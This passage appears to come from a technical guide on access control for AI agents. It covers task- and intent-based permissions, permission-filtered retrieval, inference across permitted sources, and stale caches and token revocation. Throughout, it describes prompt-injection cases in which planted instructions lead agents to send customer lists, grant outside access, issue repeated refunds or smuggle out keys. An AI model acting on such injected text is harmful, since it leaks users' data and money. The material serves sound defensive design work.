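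Commey wrote the attacks himself and ran them on one small project, so other attackers might do better. While developing ZTAC, he found eight flaws in it, seven of which were further mismatches between a name and an object. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent pointed the link at the password file and reused the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the actual file.

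Restrictions can also disappear between components. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a summary to one person, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a "send mail" credential that doesn't specify the recipient, so the mail service accepts it for anyone. They propose giving each tool an effect contract, which describes the data the tool may read, send or change. Someone must update the contract whenever the tool's behavior changes, even if its name and arguments stay the same. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to another company.

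### Counts and running totals

A call can name the right resource and stay under its limit, yet still be one call too many. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* includes a condition that works like this:

```
condition calls_left(used: int, limit: int) {
  used < limit
}
```

The tuple stores the limit, and with each check the application sends the number of calls already used. OpenFGA doesn't count the calls itself, so if the application always sent zero, every call would pass.

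A limit on calls also isn't a limit on money. The company's rule allows refunds of up to $250. If an injected instruction makes the assistant issue 50 refunds of $240, each one passes and the company loses $12,000. To keep the day's refunds within $1,000, the rule has to test

refunded today + amount ≤ 1,000.

The first four refunds would then pass, for a total of $960, and the fifth would fail. An attribute rule or a tuple condition can make this comparison once it has the running total. The company must also decide what the total covers. If it covers one task, the agent gets a new allowance with every task, and if it covers one agent, Bob can exceed the limit by using two agents.

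Simultaneous calls cause another problem. Suppose refunds total $720 when two agents each request another $240. Both checks use the old total and pass, so the company refunds $1,200 in all. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining allowance and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The first agent's reservation raises the total to $960, so the second request fails.

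If the payment service then times out, nobody knows whether the customer received the money. The system should keep the $240 reserved until the service confirms what happened. Ordinary software can safely retry with the same request identifier, which lets the service recognize a duplicate. But a language model might instead issue two $120 refunds, which the service would treat as new requests. Keeping the original $240 reserved at least means the total includes money that may already have gone out.

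### Letting earlier actions remove permissions

Bob's permissions to read the salary file and post to the company channel are risky mainly when his agent uses them in that order. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a "Trust Ratchet" for such cases. The policy lists protected events, such as reading a sensitive file, and the permissions each event removes. No later event in the task can restore those permissions, so work that needs them has to start as a new task.

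In Silverlock's example, a nightly agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to the finance channel. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the agent fetches the report, the system withdraws the agent's access to the processor and to support cases before releasing the report to the model. A note in one ledger contains an injected instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The agent's call to do so fails, although it had permission to open support cases when the task began.

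The restriction must take effect before the model receives the report, or the model could send the data out first. When parts of a task run in parallel, every enforcement point must confirm the new restrictions before the system releases the data. Silverlock describes an architecture but reports no tests of it.

All three models can apply such a restriction if another component records the event:

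- **Roles:** the component deactivates Bob's `announcer` role in the session.
- **Attributes:** the rule that permits posting also requires `context.payroll_read == false`.
- **Relationships:** the application deletes the tuple that lets the task post.

The restriction also blocks harmless posts. After reading the payroll file, Bob's assistant couldn't announce that payday has moved to Thursday. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will deny some legitimate work, and suggests using those denials to refine the policy for future tasks.

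### Permitted actions that nobody requested

Suppose Bob is allowed to read the customer list and email suppliers, and he sometimes sends a supplier part of the list for a mailing. Today he asks the agent to summarize a supplier's web page, which contains hidden instructions to email the whole list to the supplier. Bob has permission for every step, but he didn't ask the agent to send the list.

Databricks demonstrated a similar attack with a note planted in a data field. The agent gave an outside address read access to a customer table and logged this as routine audit activity. An identity-based check gave no grounds to deny any of the calls, because the agent had permission to make them all.

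Several proposals address this by turning each request into a small set of temporary permissions. In MCP Dev Summit's *Allowed to is Not Enough* (2026), the system first collects trusted references, such as email addresses from the company directory. It then converts the user's request into OpenFGA tuples for particular actions on particular resources, and locks those tuples before the agent starts work. For Bob's request, the tuples might allow only reading one web page, so a call to send email would fail. ERROR_0x06's *Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)* (2026) reports that this approach adds one model call to interpret the request and about 9 milliseconds for each check.

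Auth0 describes a version in which the application gives a model the tool descriptions and has it pick the tools a request needs. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", the model returns only the tool that creates calendar events. If a request mentions "the design channel", the application has to find that channel's identifier before it can write a tuple. Auth0 recommends asking the user when this fails, because granting access to every channel would give the agent more access than the request needs. The original permissions also become too narrow when a user adds to the request, for example by asking the agent to send out the meeting agenda.

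Silverlock recommends that people write a template for each kind of task in advance. A template might let a reconciliation task read three tables and post to one channel. Each run gets only the template permissions that the person or system starting it also has. This works well for a nightly job but less well for an assistant that receives unfamiliar requests all day.

### Tests of intent certificates

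Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, test a more detailed design. A server turns the user's request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action, resources and amounts that the request justifies. The server uses the user's own message and excludes attachments, web pages and tool results. The system then hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks every call against the certificate. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, a call with the amount 2350 fails the check.

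A call can go ahead only if

existing policy allows it ∧ the certificate is valid ∧ the call fits the certificate.

The first condition guarantees that a certificate never adds to the agent's existing permissions, even if an attacker controls the certificate's contents. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must be no broader than the request and the system must not underestimate what a tool will do.

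Zhu and Wang ran three main tests, all on tasks they had written:

- **12 simple tasks, no language model.** Seven were attacks or ambiguous requests. Hiding tools alone let unsafe actions through in two of the seven, while checking the calls stopped them all.
- **176 tasks, no language model.** Zhu and Wang supplied correct certificates. A combined measure of unjustified access to risky tools and acceptance of calls outside the request fell from 100% to zero. No unsafe action was completed even without certificates, because the underlying system already held risky changes for review.
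- **306 trials with real models.** The system completed no unsafe actions. However, in 9% to 27% of attack and mismatch tasks, it accepted a draft action that went beyond the request.

Stricter certificate rules would have removed those drafts, but the agent would have completed much less legitimate work. Zhu and Wang wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks. The trials suggest that the checks worked and that the weak point was how accurately a model could turn a request into limits.

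### When a model writes the permissions

The main objection to all designs that infer permissions from a request is that a language model's mistake can produce a bad permission as well as a bad call. *From Scopes To Intent*, by Hingnikar and Aguiar, who work on authorization products at Okta, says that inferring intent is not a solved problem.

The inferred permissions can be too narrow, as they often were with Noyan's classifier, or too broad. In Auth0's example of an attack, a malicious instruction to forward all customer contacts to an outside address is attached to the user's own request to schedule a meeting. A planning model that reads the whole message might grant permission for both. If it writes a tuple for the export, the later permission check will allow it, although Auth0 argues that this check is the real security boundary regardless of how the tuples were created.

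Interpreting only what the user typed protects against instructions in web pages, but not against text that the user pastes in. Restricting the result to permissions the user already has limits the damage. The system can also ask the user before adding a permission, which is much safer than letting a model add it. AC4A has an automatic mode that adds whatever permissions the agent turns out to need, but Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode provides no security beyond a log.

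Task-based or intent-based control is better understood as a new way to manage permissions, in which software creates them for each request and removes them afterwards. Some advocates present it as a fourth model because roles and attributes have no built-in concept of a task that begins and ends, but the existing models can evaluate its permissions. OpenFGA evaluates a task's tuples like any others, and an intent certificate is a set of attributes that a rule compares with the call.

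### How each model handles these facts

| Fact | Roles | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource named in an argument | Yes, if a role covers it | Yes | Yes, including through folders and groups |
| Amount | No | Yes | With a condition |
| Count or running total | No | If another component supplies it | With a condition, if another component supplies it |
| Earlier actions | By deactivating roles | As a recorded value | By changing tuples |
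| Purpose | As a choice of active roles | As limits taken from the request | As permissions for one task |

Attribute rules fit amounts, totals and history best because they can compare any value the enforcement point supplies. Relationship tuples work well for expressing purpose when the request concerns particular documents or channels. Roles are too coarse for most of these facts but can still set an outer limit on what a task receives.

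A permission check remains useful even when an attacker has completely misled the agent. Suppose a malicious web page controls Alice's assistant during a task that permits only reading the page and posting to the project X channel. The assistant can't read payroll, issue a refund or post to the company channel. It can still post a false summary or copy anything in its context into the project channel. Similarly, in the two attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent sent a secret key to an address that the policy allowed, once in encoded form and once split across two requests.

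## Documents retrieved for a model: filtering search results by permission

When Alice asks her assistant what the launch will cost, the model calls a search tool with the text of her question as the only argument. The call doesn't name any documents. Checking it can establish whether Alice may search, but not whether she may read the results, because they aren't known until the search runs.

Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. The software first splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then converts the question into a vector, finds the k nearest passage vectors and gives the model the matching passages.

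The software has to remove forbidden passages before the model receives them. Retrieving everything and telling the model not to reveal payroll data to Alice is unreliable. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates once the text is in its context. A model that refuses to state Bob's salary may still confirm that he earns more than Carol, or use the figure to estimate the launch's cost. Training doesn't solve this either. According to *Permit* (2026), training a model to follow general safety norms can make it equally cautious with users who have different permissions, whereas Alice and Bob need different answers to the same question.

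Suppose the company has 5 million documents, each with a single vector for simplicity. Alice can view 100,000 of them, or 2%, and the assistant needs the ten most relevant.

### Search, then check each result

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* describes this as the most common approach:

1. The index receives the question and returns the nearest documents, regardless of who may view them.
2. The enforcement point sends a batch check with Alice's identity and the documents' identifiers.
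3. The software discards the documents that fail and gives the model the nearest ten that remain.

Relationship engines suit this design because their basic operation is checking whether one user can access one document. The index doesn't need to store permissions.

The cost depends on how many candidates the search has to examine. If Alice can view a fraction p of the documents, and permission is unrelated to relevance, finding k permitted results takes on average

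k / p = 10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) calls the multiplier the inflation factor. It is the number of documents in the index divided by the number the user may see, rounded up. For Alice, it is 50.

If a developer retrieves only ten candidates, the chance that Alice can view none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The assistant may then tell her that the company has no information on the subject. Even 500 candidates would include fewer than ten permitted documents in about 46% of searches, and a 95% chance of finding at least ten requires about 780. Instead of using a fixed number of candidates, the software can fetch further batches until it has enough permitted documents.

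Permission and relevance are often related. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) measures this by comparing the share of documents near the question that the user can view with the share she can view in the whole collection. If Alice asks about project X and can view 40% of the nearest documents, 25 candidates will include ten she can view, on average. If she asks about salaries, the nearest several thousand documents may all be payroll documents she can't view. The search could continue until it found ten she can view, but they would have little to do with her question, so the software should stop at some minimum relevance and return nothing.

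AuthZed's *Access Control in RAG with Pinecone and SpiceDB* points out that the time spent on permission checks grows with the number of search results, not the size of the collection. At 5 milliseconds each, 500 checks run in sequence would still take 2.5 seconds, so it is important to batch them.

The main security weakness of checking permissions after retrieval is that forbidden documents leave the index before the check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this design as insufficient alone, because a single faulty filter lets the passage reach the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG security research, also finds late checks far riskier than early ones. It cites a test in which moving the check into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The test and the difference are both small, but the reasoning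 is sound. Developers who prefer to check after retrieval can reduce the risk by having the index return only identifiers and fetching the text once the checks succeed.

### List permitted documents, then search among them

The software can instead start with a reverse query, which lists the documents Alice may view, and pass their identifiers to the search. The index then returns the ten nearest documents on that list, so forbidden documents never leave the index. Relationship engines suit this design too, since they can follow the graph outward from Alice.

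This design is expensive for people with broad access. An auditor who can view 3 million documents needs a list of 3 million identifiers for each question, and at 36 characters each, the list is 108 megabytes. The costs of the two designs move in opposite directions:

| Person | Documents they can view | Candidates when searching first | Identifiers when listing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 500 (0.01%) | 100,000 | 500 |
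| Alice | 100,000 (2%) | 500 | 100,000 |
| The auditor | 3,000,000 (60%) | 17 | 3,000,000 |

With N documents in total, searching first examines k/p candidates and listing first produces pN identifiers. Their product is kN, here 50 million, whatever the person's access. The two numbers are equal when p = √(k/N), about 0.14%, or roughly 7,000 documents. Examining a candidate and producing an identifier take different amounts of work, so the two methods will take equal work at a different value of p.

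OpenFGA's *Search With Permissions* recommends listing the objects a user can view before searching them when there are around 1,000 and they are a small share of the total. With more objects, the application has to page through the whole list before it can rank anything. Using a partial list is worse than waiting for the full one, because Alice can't tell when the search has missed the best documents. At OpenFGA's default limit of 1,000 results, the search would cover only 1% of her documents.

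The application can shorten the list by asking for folders instead of documents, so project X takes one entry rather than 200. However, the search then misses any document shared with Alice individually from another folder. If a folder can contain documents with tighter restrictions than the folder itself, each result also needs its own permission check.

A product can choose between the designs for each user, as Mixpeek, a search service that integrates with OpenFGA, does. By default, it lists the documents a user may see before searching if there are few of them. Otherwise, it searches first and checks permissions on the results.

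### Store permission labels in the index

In the third design, each passage carries labels such as `area = project-x`, and the search considers only passages whose labels match a filter. Attribute-based rules suit this design because a policy engine can turn them into filters for the index, as Cerbos' *Access Control for RAG* describes. For Alice, the filter might require the area to be `project-x` or `public`. It can also apply her assistant's limits by requiring the area to be on both Alice's list and the assistant's.

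It is hard to search quickly while applying the filter. HNSW, a common type of index, links each vector to some of its near neighbors, and a search follows these links towards the query's vector. If most neighbors are forbidden, the search can pass through them, which wastes computation, or skip them, which may leave no route to the permitted ones.

In *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System*, Lu, Caminal and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on four collections of 5 to 10 million vectors. They tuned each method to 95% recall, meaning it found 95% of the ten nearest permitted results on average. On one collection of 5 million, with 1% of vectors permitted, a method that passed through forbidden vectors compared the question with about 23,000 vectors. Another method, NaviX, tests permissions first and looks at neighbors' neighbors to get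 past forbidden vectors. It made only 246 comparisons but 71,800 permission tests, compared with 2,600 tests for the first method. Each test takes little work in a standalone program but more in a database, where it may require looking up several pages of stored data.

Some methods were much slower on questions about forbidden subjects. With 1% of vectors permitted, NaviX handled 53% fewer queries per second when the nearest vectors tended to be forbidden than when they tended to be permitted. A method that fetched batches and filtered them afterwards handled 89% fewer, while ScaNN, which groups vectors into clusters instead of linking them, handled 6% more. These measurements exclude the time needed to work out which rows a user may see, because Lu and colleagues gave each method that information in advance.

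Accuracy can suffer as well as speed. In a harder test in *RACORN* (2026), 1% of vectors were permitted, and four fifths of those were the farthest from the question. NaviX and a similar method, ACORN-1, achieved recall below 5% at best. Comparing the question with every permitted vector avoids this problem, and the work depends only on how many there are. Alice's search needs 100,000 comparisons, which is often acceptable, but the auditor's needs 3 million.

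Labels are also hard to maintain when permissions change. If project X's 200 documents have 30 passages each, moving their folder to an area with different permissions means relabeling 6,000 passages. Labeling passages with groups rather than people avoids relabeling when someone joins the project team, because the application looks up their new group at the next search.

### Partition the index by role

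The company can also build a separate index for each role, containing only the documents that role may read. The software looks up Alice's roles, searches the index for each and merges the results. It never searches documents she may not read, but a document that five roles can read takes up space in five indexes.

Roles suit partitioning because an organization has far fewer roles than users, and its roles change slowly. Under role-based access control, a user has the union of her roles' permissions, so merging the results from those roles' indexes gives the right answer. Merging doesn't work for an assistant limited to what both it and Alice may read, because that requires the intersection of their permissions. The software would have to search Alice's indexes and then filter the results by the assistant's permissions.

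*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. HoneyBee starts with a single index and repeatedly moves roles from the largest index to a new one, each time choosing the move that it estimates will reduce search time the most for the extra memory used. It stops when it reaches a memory limit. Some of the resulting indexes still contain documents that a particular user isn't allowed to see, so HoneyBee filters the results after each search.

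They tested it on a million Wikipedia passages with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. The comparison was a shared PostgreSQL index that filtered results after the search, and recall was 95% for the top ten. Memory figures are multiples of what the shared index used:

| Structure of the invented roles | Average share a user can view | Memory with one index per role | Memory with one index per role combination | HoneyBee's gain over the shared index |
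|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the memory |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 | 74.9 | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the memory |
| Two layers, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0 | 134 | Over 2 times faster with about 3 times the memory |
| Two layers, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0 | 408 | Little to gain |

The gains were largest where each user could see few documents and the roles formed a clear hierarchy. In the last row, users could see so many documents that filtering a shared index was about as fast as using a separate index for each role.

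HoneyBee's best result, 13.5 times faster with 1.24 times the memory, came from retrieving 100 results under the hierarchy. The number of candidates that a shared index must retrieve explains most of the speedup. When a user can access 3.6% of the documents, finding 100 permitted results should take about 100 / 0.036 ≈ 2,800 candidates, and Zhong and colleagues found that the shared index needed more than 3,000. An assistant that reads only a few passages per question would gain less.

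Han and colleagues divide the data more finely, into blocks of documents that exactly the same roles can read. Their system, Veda, copies some blocks and merges others to fit a storage limit. It first searches the indexes that contain only permitted documents. If these supply ten close matches, Veda can often stop early when it searches the mixed indexes, which also contain documents that aren't permitted.

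In tests, Veda was 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that past queries used most, and 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee. The datasets were a million image vectors, 2 million vectors from papers and 212,000 from Amazon book reviews. The default limit was 10% extra storage, less than HoneyBee used in its own best results, so the comparison may have put HoneyBee at a disadvantage.

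On the image vectors, Veda kept recall at 99% or higher even when questions concerned documents the role couldn't read. Recall fell to between 90% and 93% for HoneyBee and the shared index. Missing a document doesn't leak anything, but Han and colleagues note that it could change a treatment decision if the collection holds clinical records.

Both studies used invented permissions, so a company should measure its own before choosing. Partitioning isn't always faster. Han and colleagues keep an extra shared index for queries that are allowed to search more than 80% of the data.

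The reason to partition the most sensitive documents is to isolate them rather than to gain speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines three of these designs in its example of an insurance company: a separate index for restricted documents, labels to filter the rest, and a further check on each result in case a label is wrong.

### When copied permissions go out of date

A Google Drive user may have access to tens of thousands of files that are still a tiny share of the total. Listing those files before searching takes too long, and searching first and then checking permissions discards nearly every result. In this case, OpenFGA recommends that the application keep its own copy of the permissions beside its data and update it from the authorization engine's record of changes.

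Auth0 FGA's *FGA Permissions Index* describes a commercial version. The service works out each user's permissions in advance and sends the application rows to insert or delete, such as "Alice can view the design document". The application can then find Alice's documents with an ordinary database join, even among millions of documents. But one change to the graph can affect many rows. If a team of 25 loses access to the project X folder, which holds 200 documents, and has no other route to it, the application has to delete 25 × 200 = 5,000 rows.

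Auth0 FGA's *Best Practices* gives the normal delay as a few seconds. The delay can grow much longer if the connection fails. The application may not detect this if it calculates the copy's age only when an update arrives, because the recorded age then stays at its last normal value. If the application records an update as received before saving its effects, a crash between the two steps causes it to skip that update when it restarts. If the skipped update deleted Alice's access, she keeps that access in the copy indefinitely. Auth0 FGA therefore recommends saving the change before recording progress, and checking the copy's age on every request. If the copy is too old, the application can query the permission service directly or refuse the search.

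According to Auth0 FGA, an ordinary search page can reasonably show a document's title for a few seconds after someone loses access, because a live check will stop them when they click on it. When an assistant searches, the result is the text itself, and the model may use it immediately without a further check. The application should therefore run a live check on the selected results before passing them to the model. If it does most of the filtering with the copy, it needs about ten live checks per question rather than 500.

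The live check catches access that someone has just withdrawn, but it can't restore documents missing from the copy. If Bob shares a file with Alice and she asks about it straight away, the assistant may not find it.

### Answers that combine permitted sources

Suppose Alice can read two monthly budgets for project X, which give the team's total pay, and a staff notice about who joined. The total rose from $62,000 to $68,000 in the month that Carol joined, and nothing else changed, so Carol earns $6,000 a month. Alice can't open the salary file, but an assistant that retrieves all three documents can tell her Carol's salary without failing any permission check.

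Tallam calls this aggregation inference. Given permitted sources d₁, …, dⱼ and an answer r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ), the problem is to decide whether the user may receive r. In an agent, f is a language model, so nobody can specify in advance what it will infer. Access control based on roles, attributes or relationships misses the problem when it checks each access separately. Tallam cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together broke security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

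Alice could have done the subtraction herself, and the company might reasonably decide that the budgets are too detailed and restrict them instead. But an assistant makes such inferences much easier, because it can compare thousands of documents that no employee would read side by side.

Tallam considers the problem unsolved in general but suggests limiting which sources an agent may combine. The software can block the answer whenever the sources in the model's context include a forbidden combination. Listing forbidden pairs of documents is impractical, since 5 million documents form about 12.5 trillion pairs, but forbidding pairs of subject labels instead leaves only 780 pairs to review if there are 40 labels. The rule also has to cover what Alice learned earlier, or she could get around it by asking about the budget on Monday and the new staff on Tuesday.

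A system that enforces such rules needs a record of which sources contributed to each answer. Tallam reports on a system that records how messages and tool results depend on each other and applies fixed rules to that record. The system raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. If investigators find that someone should never have had access to a source, they can use the same record to identify the answers that used that source.

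Saved summaries need permissions of their own. If Bob's assistant summarizes a legal opinion and the launch plan, then saves the result in the project X folder, everyone on the team can read it through the folder. A safer default is

viewers(summary) ⊆ viewers(d₁) ∩ … ∩ viewers(dⱼ),

so that only people who can read every source can read the summary. This prevents a summary from exposing a document its reader couldn't open, but Alice would still receive Carol's salary, since she can read all three sources.

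Filtering can also make an answer misleading. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks which liabilities could change a company's valuation, but the agent can't access a restricted memo about one of them. The agent may give a partial answer but shouldn't present it as complete. Naming the memo would reveal that it exists, so the agent could say in every answer that it searched only the documents available to the analyst.

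## Stale permissions: caching, consistency and revocation at agent speed

Suppose Bob removes the shared assistant from the payroll folder. The permission store records the change immediately, but a server in another region may still be using a copy from a few seconds earlier, or the assistant may hold a token that lists its old role. In either case, the assistant can still read the folder until the copy updates or the token expires, and it can do far more in that time than a person can.

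### Why permission services make copies

A tool call has to wait for its permission check, so the check must be quick. Reading from one central database would be slow for distant users. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar kept full copies of its data in more than 30 places. The five replicas that vote on each change were all in the eastern and central United States, so a check in Singapore that required the very latest data might have to wait for a response from the United States.

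Caching also helps prevent overload when many checks need the same record. If a search finds 200 documents that all depend on the same staff group, 200 checks need that group's members at once. Zanzibar's servers cache full and partial results for each other. When identical requests arrive together, a server processes one while the others wait for its result.

In a sample week in December 2018, Zanzibar handled up to 4.2 million checks a second but only 25,000 writes. Nearly all the checks could use data at least ten seconds old. Their median response time peaked at about 3 milliseconds, their 95th percentile at 11 and their 99.9th at 93. Checks that needed fresher data were about a hundredth as common and often had to contact another region.

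### The new enemy problem

Old copies of permissions are most dangerous when someone adds a secret just after a person or agent has lost access. That person or agent can then see material that others added because they thought it was safe. Pang and colleagues call this the new enemy problem.

It can happen when a check mixes old and new permission data. Consider these events, with times in seconds:

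- **100:** Bob removes the assistant from the payroll folder.
- **102:** Carol moves a new file, the bonus list, into the folder, and the file inherits the folder's permissions.
- **104:** The assistant requests the bonus list.

The check has to look up which folder the file is in and who can view that folder:

| File's location as of | Folder's viewers as of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | Deny: the file isn't in the folder yet |
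| 101 | 101 | Deny: the file isn't in the folder yet |
| 103 | 103 | Deny: the assistant is no longer a viewer |
| 103 | 99 | Allow |

The real permissions never allowed this call, but the mixture in the last row does.

The problem can also occur when all the permission data come from the same moment. Suppose the file was in the folder all along, and Carol adds the bonus figures to it at 102. A check at 104 that uses permissions from 99 will let the assistant read the file, and the document server will return the current text, including the bonus figures.

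### Snapshots and consistency tokens

Zanzibar avoids mixing permission data from different times by evaluating each check against a single snapshot, the state of all that data at one moment. For this to work, when one change leads to another, the second must get a later timestamp, even if the only link between them is a conversation between two people. Zanzibar relies on Spanner, Google's global database, to guarantee this.

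To avoid applying old permissions to new content, Zanzibar uses consistency tokens, which Google calls zookies:

1. Carol saves the bonus figures. The document server asks Zanzibar whether she may edit the file, and Zanzibar evaluates this check on the latest data.
2. Zanzibar allows the edit and returns a token that encodes the current time, 102.
3. The document server saves the new text and the token together, in one indivisible write.
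4. When the assistant requests the file at 104, the document server sends the stored token with the check.
5. Zanzibar may use any snapshot from 102 or later. All of these include Bob's change at 100, so it denies the call.

If R is the time of the removal, C the time of the content change and S the time of the snapshot, then

R < C ≤ S,

so the check always takes the removal into account.

The token sets only a minimum snapshot time, so Zanzibar can use any later snapshot that a nearby server already has. It rounds snapshot times up to a coarse interval, such as one or ten seconds, so that most of the recent checks use the same few snapshots and can share cached results. Rounding up is safe because a later snapshot includes every earlier change.

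### When an old answer does no harm

If a document's content hasn't changed since someone's access was removed, the token doesn't guarantee that a check reflects the removal. AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) explains why this is usually acceptable. If Alice lost access three seconds ago and the text is the same, opening the document shows her only what she could already have read. The argument doesn't apply to actions, because a stale check could let her delete the document just after she lost permission to do so.

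Even for reading, the argument is weaker when the reader is an agent. Counting everything Alice could have read as already read makes little difference for one person over a few seconds. But an agent that had never opened most of project X's 200 documents could download all of them in ten seconds, at 20 a second. If a company removes the agent because an attacker has taken control of it, a ten-second delay in revoking its access could let the attacker take them all.

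### Consistency settings in SpiceDB and OpenFGA

SpiceDB lets an application choose a consistency level for each request. By default, a check uses a recent snapshot that is probably cached. According to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*, the main cause of delay is the interval to which SpiceDB rounds its snapshots, normally 5 seconds. AuthZed's *Commands* lists two settings that can add to this delay. SpiceDB may keep using a snapshot for an extra 10% of the interval, and with CockroachDB it goes back another 4.8 seconds to read from a nearby replica. If these delays add up, a check could use data about 10 seconds old.

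OpenFGA's cache is off by default, and OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* says that all queries then have strong consistency. But OpenFGA recommends turning on the cache for checks in production, and the cache keeps results for 10 seconds by default. A developer who tests with the default settings may therefore not see a stale answer until the system goes live.

| What the application needs | SpiceDB | OpenFGA |
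|---|---|---|
| A fast answer (the default) | `minimize_latency`: a recent snapshot | `MINIMIZE_LATENCY`: the cache, if it is on |
| Data no older than a given change | `at_least_as_fresh`, with a token | No equivalent yet |
| Data from one exact moment | `at_exact_snapshot`, with a token | No equivalent |
| The latest data | `fully_consistent` | `HIGHER_CONSISTENCY` |

In both systems, the option in the last row skips the cache, which makes checks slower and puts more load on the database. The exact-moment level is mainly for paging through a long list, and it fails if SpiceDB has already deleted the old data. AuthZed's *Consistency* recommends this level only for short periods.

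OpenFGA's cache can hold the answers to parts of a check, such as whether the assistant can view the payroll folder. If that answer is still in the cache when Carol adds the bonus list, a check on the new file could combine it with the file's new location. This is the mixture that Zanzibar's snapshots prevent. OpenFGA is considering consistency tokens, but for now it suggests storing the time of each resource's last change and using this rule:

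skip the cache if last change + cache lifetime > now.

The rule is a reasonable substitute, but the sample code on the same page reverses the two cases. It uses the cache for documents that have just changed and skips it for all the others, so a developer who copies it will get the extra uncached checks without the protection against stale permissions.

SpiceDB's protection against the new enemy problem also depends on its database. On CockroachDB, it guarantees this protection by making all writes overlap by default, which limits how many it can process. AuthZed lets operators relax this setting if they can accept weaker protection.

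### Roles in tokens and attributes in caches

Role-based systems often keep copies of permissions in access tokens. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, treats every token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the server issued the token. Suppose Bob's token lists `payroll-manager` and lasts an hour. If he changes jobs a minute after signing in, a service that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the role for another 59 minutes.

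Attributes can pass through several copies before they reach a rule, and their maximum staleness is the sum of the delays at each copy. Suppose the human resources system records Bob's move to marketing at 9:00. The staff directory imports changes every 15 minutes, and the policy information point caches directory values for 5 minutes. The refund rule could treat Bob as finance staff until 9:20, even though the engine evaluates the rule for every call. If a login server instead copies his department from the directory into a one-hour token, the error could last until 10:15.

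Relationship engines can have the same problem. Okta FGA, a hosted service based on OpenFGA, has two levels of cache that last 10 seconds each, so a result can be out of date for about 20 seconds at worst, according to an answer in the forum thread *Is there caching and can it be modified?*. The answer predates the option for users to skip the cache.

Some systems also cache the final decision. Open Data Hub, an open-source platform for running AI models, caches users' groups and the results of policy checks. Each cache entry is specific to a user, a set of groups, a subscription and a model, so one user can't receive another's result. A company that caches decisions for a shared assistant should also include the agent and the task in each entry. Otherwise, the system could reuse a decision about one of Alice's tasks for a different task.

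Planned expiry times, such as "until Friday", avoid most of this delay because every copy of the grant includes them. Only unplanned changes have to reach every copy.

### How many calls get through

The number of calls an agent can make after losing a permission is

exposure = calls per second × seconds of staleness.

This table compares a person who makes one request every ten seconds with agents that make five calls a second each:

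| Caller | 10-second cache | Five-minute token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 30 | 360 |
| One agent | 50 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| Twenty agents in parallel | 1,000 | 30,000 | 360,000 |

These are upper limits. If a revocation comes at a random point in a cached result's 10-second lifetime, the average for one agent is 25 calls. An agent that waits for a language model before every call will often make fewer than five calls a second, but it can request several tools at once or write a script that calls a tool in a loop.

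The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, because a single deletion can do more damage than fifty reads of the same document.

Parakhin compares four ways to limit exposure. In one simulation, the system revoked an agent's permission at the start, and the agent kept making 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time:

| Method | Maximum calls after revocation | Calls in the simulation |
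|---|---|---|
| Let the credential expire | rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Check for revocation at intervals | rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Send the revocation to every agent | rate × network delay | 500 |
| Limit the number of calls per credential | the limit | 50 |

Only the last method, which limits the calls per credential, caps how many calls an agent can make after revocation, regardless of its speed. In the simulation, each credential allowed 50 calls. The agent then had to request a new one, and the server refused because it had revoked the permission. Sending the revocation to every agent is fast but less reliable, because one unreachable agent can delay the process or keep its access.

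The 120-fold difference between expiry and a call limit follows from the chosen settings of a 60-tick lifetime and a 50-call limit. The call limit had no advantage in another simulation of a bank whose agents were much less active. About 32 calls got through with a call limit of 60, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for sending out the revocation.

A limit of n calls is stricter than a lifetime of L seconds only if the agent makes more than n/L calls a second. With a limit of 50 calls and a lifetime of 10 seconds, the two are equal at 5 calls a second. But an agent that makes one call a minute could use a 50-call credential for 50 minutes. A credential can have both limits, so that the exposure is at most

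min(n, calls per second × L).

Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so twenty agents with 50 calls each could still make 1,000 calls. Lowering the limit from 50 calls to 10 means the agent has to renew its credential after 10% of its calls instead of 2%. The limit also doesn't control which calls the agent makes, so an attacker could use them for the most damaging ones.

### Where to pay for fresh data

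The company can choose the consistency level according to what a tool does:

| Request | Data the check should use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the available tools | A recent snapshot or the cache | The list may be a few seconds out of date |
| `read_document` | At least as recent as the last change to the document or its permissions | The application has to store tokens |
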